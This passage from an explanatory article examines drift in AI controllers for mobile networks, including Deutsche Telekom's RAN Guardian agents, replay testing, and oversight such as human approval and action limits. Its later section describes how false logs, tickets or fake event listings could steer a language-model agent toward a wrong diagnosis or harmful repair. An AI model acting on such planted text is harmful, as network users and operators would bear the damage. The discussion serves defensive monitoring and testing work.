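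The first and last rows look almost the same, but the first calls for retraining and the last for repairing the counter. In the last case, a controller that retrained automatically would learn from the false rewards, as would ADORN. Only a separate measurement of service, such as traffic on the link to the core network, can distinguish the two cases.

### From a drift alarm to a new policy

After an alarm, engineers have to find the cause, train a new policy if necessary, and show that it is better before it controls the network. Lu and colleagues found that current Open RAN studies of reinforcement learning do not "demonstrate a complete pipeline from drift detection to policy validation". The studies also do not compare scheduled retraining with retraining after an alarm, a comparison that Liu and colleagues made for traffic forecasts.

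Researchers have tested parts of the process. Lu and colleagues describe work by Nagib and others, who reused a controller's earlier policies when network conditions changed. Reusing them improved the controller's initial performance and reduced the variance of its reward by 64.6% compared with the alternatives tested. But the researchers knew when the conditions had changed, so the experiment did not test detection. Studies of models that learn continuously in Open RAN mostly concern traffic classification and intrusion detection, where a new version of the model can't directly disrupt the network.

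Validation is difficult because old data show only the results of the old policy's actions. Engineers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to decisions that the new policy would make more often. For n separate decisions with rewards $r_i$, the estimated average reward of the new policy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{new}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{old}(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i,$$

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. If the old policy raised an offset 10% of the time in some state and the new one would do so 50% of the time, each such decision counts five times. If the old policy never raised it, the data contain no information about the result.

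The weights multiply when decisions affect each other. Ten decisions in a row, each with a weight of five, give the sequence a weight of almost ten million, so one unusually good evening can determine the estimate. The calculation also needs complete records, but according to Lu and colleagues, operators often log measurements, commands and results in separate systems and at different times, so someone has to align them first.

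A shadow run is less informative for a controller than for a forecaster. It can reveal slow responses, forbidden actions and disagreements with the current controller. But the new controller's actions are not carried out, so the run doesn't reveal what reward they would have earned. Lu and colleagues describe an intermediate step by Gassert and Althoff, in which the old controller stays in control while the new one gradually takes over in selected states.

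Restoring an old policy doesn't help if the network has changed since that policy was trained. Lu and colleagues found no common Open RAN rules for recording a controller's decisions, approving a new policy or restoring an old one.

Researchers mostly train controllers in simulators, emulators or controlled testbeds, because an untrained policy could disrupt service on a commercial network. Lu and colleagues' university has a private 5G network with seven radio units and more than 20 commercial smartphones. It offers real radio conditions but is far too small for measuring how often a monitor would raise false alarms across thousands of cells.

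### RAN Guardian, a language-model agent on a live network

Deutsche Telekom uses a different kind of agent, based on a large language model, on its commercial network in Germany. It announced in November 2025 that RAN Guardian, a system of several such agents that it developed with Google Cloud, was live. One agent searches public websites and social media for events and estimates their size and location. A second checks whether nearby cells can handle the expected traffic, monitors them in real time and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, for example by reallocating capacity or changing settings, and records its actions and their results.

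The available performance figures come from the operator. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports that RAN Guardian started more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the Carnival season of February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites serving about 130 large events. Five of the sites reached peak load, and RAN Guardian adjusted them.

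These figures show that the agent acts on a live network and that it intervened at fewer than 1% of the sites it checked during Carnival, but not whether the interventions helped. Load at a parade falls when people go home, even if no agent intervenes, and Geelen gives no results for similar sites where RAN Guardian did not intervene. The release also gives no false alarm rate or count of overloads the agent missed.

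The operator's claims about speed also differ. The launch release says that work that used to take about an hour now takes a few minutes, while Geelen reports a drop from hours to about a minute. Neither explains how the operator measured the time, and a faster agent can still make wrong changes.

RAN Guardian's records could create the same feedback as a load-balancing agent's. If the agent adds capacity at a site during Carnival but records only the load and the good result, it may predict the next year that the site needs no extra capacity. The launch release says that the agent records actions as well as outcomes, which makes it possible to avoid this mistake, but doesn't explain how the agent uses the records.

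In 2026 Deutsche Telekom introduced an extension, MINDR, which covers the links between sites and the core network as well as the RAN. The operator planned the first production releases for later that year. Its factsheet, *MINDR* (2026), says that the agents "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate" and that several agents check each suspected cause to reduce false alarms. If three agents were each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all rely on the same language model and telemetry, they may make the same mistakes, and the majority's error rate could stay close to 10%.

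*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the operator wants more autonomy but will keep human approval for critical changes. The launch release, the MINDR announcement and the factsheet do not say which changes need approval, how the operator monitors the agents for drift, or whether it retests them after changing the language model.

Engineers could review every action of an agent like RAN Guardian afterwards, since a hundred actions in a month is three or four a day. An xApp that acts every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, and Li and colleagues rightly say that human oversight of every decision does not scale. For slow agents, the share of recommendations that engineers reject is also a useful drift signal, provided they examine each one. An operator could test whether they do by occasionally including a recommendation known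 to be wrong.

### When the model, prompt, tools or documents change

A language-model agent can start behaving differently even when the network and its telemetry have not changed, and a new version of the language model may be the cause. *RAN Guardian Agent* (2025), a Deutsche Telekom factsheet from March, says the system used Google's Gemini 2.0. By the launch in November, it used Gemini 2.5. In RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom pushes AI at MWC 2026* (2026), an executive at the operator says new capabilities will arrive every six to nine months. A record of the agent's normal behaviour may therefore be out of date before it covers a full year of seasons and events.

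Changing the prompt, the written instructions the agent receives with each task, can have a similar effect. If someone responds to a complaint by adding "avoid unnecessary changes", the agent may stop helping sites that need it.

The agent's tools, the programs it calls to read measurements or alter settings, can change too. Suppose an update causes a tool to report a load of 90% as "0.9" instead of "90". The agent might conclude that a crowded cell is almost empty. It receives corrupted data even though the telemetry is correct at its source.

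Many agents also look up stored documents, such as repair guides. If an operator adds a new guide without removing the old one, the agent may follow either, depending on which its search returns. A monitor of network traffic would not detect any of these changes until the agent had acted on them. Engineers should therefore log the versions of the model, prompt, tools and documents with every action.

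### Replaying fixed incidents

To detect such changes before they affect customers, engineers can store past incidents, with the measurements, tool responses and documents as they were at the time, and rerun the agent on them after every update. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the agent. This is similar to testing a retrained model on a reference set, but engineers need to run each incident more than once because language models can respond differently to the same input.

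Suppose a healthy agent handles an incident correctly in 95% of runs, and an update reduces this to 80%. A single run can't reliably reveal the change. If engineers run the incident 50 times and raise an alarm at six or more failures, they detect the change about 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. With 40 stored incidents, this would cause one or two false alarms on average after each harmless update. Raising the threshold to eight failures lowers the false alarm rate for each incident to about 0.3%, but also lowers the detection rate to 81%.

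Testing an agent more times does not make up for testing it on too few kinds of incident. A thousand runs on the traffic surge from a football match show little about how the agent would handle a cable cut.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as correct. Mirza, in *Agentic drift*, describes a testing system that IBM sells with its telecom agent. The testing system uses a language model to judge whether an answer has the right meaning, since an answer such as "5 active incidents in Houston" can be worded in many ways. It also checks the steps the agent took. In Mirza's example, an agent has to find two separate fibre routes between two sites. After a model update, it starts skipping the check that the routes are separate. The answer may look fine, but one cut cable could disconnect both routes.

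Checking the steps is sensible, but these are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Mirza gives an invented example rather than test results. The language model that judges the answers can also drift. If it is updated together with the agent, both may start to accept the same mistake. Engineers should keep the judge's version fixed and test it on answers that people have already graded.

Replays, like a detector's reference set, can also show whether a problem on the live network comes from the agent. If it does, engineers can restore the old model, prompt, tools and documents one at a time until the old behaviour returns. Some problems arise only from a combination of components, such as a new model that responds incorrectly to an old prompt, so restoring one component may appear to solve the problem.

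Stored incidents have two other limits. If a new version of the agent requests a measurement that the old one never used, the recording contains no response to it. Engineers can also see only what the agent would do, not how the network would react, as in a shadow run. A simulator can supply both the missing measurement and the network's reaction, but their accuracy depends on how well it represents the network.

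Few operators seem able to document tests of this kind. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports a survey by IBM and the industry body TM Forum in which 72% of telecom providers considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. A TM Forum executive says that many providers lack the processes to monitor performance and detect drift. Both organisations have an interest in this finding, because IBM sells testing and TM Forum has launched a certificate for trustworthy AI. Still, the wording of the questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

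### False logs, telemetry and event listings

False data can mislead an agent whose model, prompt, tools and documents are all sound. Lu and colleagues summarise studies of reinforcement-learning controllers in which falsified signal reports or jamming caused the network to miss its service targets and recover only after a delay. Language-model agents face the same risk from false numbers. They also read text, such as error logs, repair tickets and web pages, and someone who can write to one of these may be able to suggest a false cause of a fault or a harmful repair.

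Detectors for falsified radio reports offer limited protection against false text in logs. MARRS, for example, looks for measurements that are inconsistent with each other, but a false sentence in a log can leave every measurement unchanged.

RAN Guardian takes its list of events from public sources that outsiders can write to, so a fake festival listing could lead it to prepare capacity where nobody needs it. Deutsche Telekom says that the agent verifies the information automatically. *KI-Agenten für das Mobilfunknetz der Telekom* (2025), the German version of the launch announcement, describes this as a checking loop within the agent. Such a loop can find contradictions, but it may miss a false listing that several websites have copied.

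Measured load is better evidence than an event listing, because a fake event adds no traffic. At Carnival, RAN Guardian reportedly checked 611 sites but changed only the five that reached peak load, which suggests that it does not act on listings alone. If so, a false listing would mostly waste monitoring effort, and an attacker would also have to falsify the load measurements to trigger a change.

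An operator can measure an agent's resistance to false records by adding them to copies of stored incidents. Suppose the agent handles 95 of 100 clean copies correctly but only 70 of the 100 altered ones, and reports a contradiction in 40 of the altered copies. The false records caused about 25 additional failures, and the detection rate is 40%. Engineers should also count how often the agent reports a contradiction in the clean copies, because an agent that reported one in every copy would have a detection rate of 100%.

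Limits outside the agent can reduce the damage when it fails to notice a false record, because they do not depend on recognising the deception. If an agent may change at most five sites an hour without approval, a false report of a regional failure can affect five sites before an engineer has to review it. TelecomTV describes a TM Forum contest in October 2026 in which 40 teams built controls for agents in a simulated telecom network. The winning team's system monitored the agents' performance for drift, stopped operations that exceeded preset limits and asked a person to decide. TelecomTV gives no detection or false alarm rate for the system.
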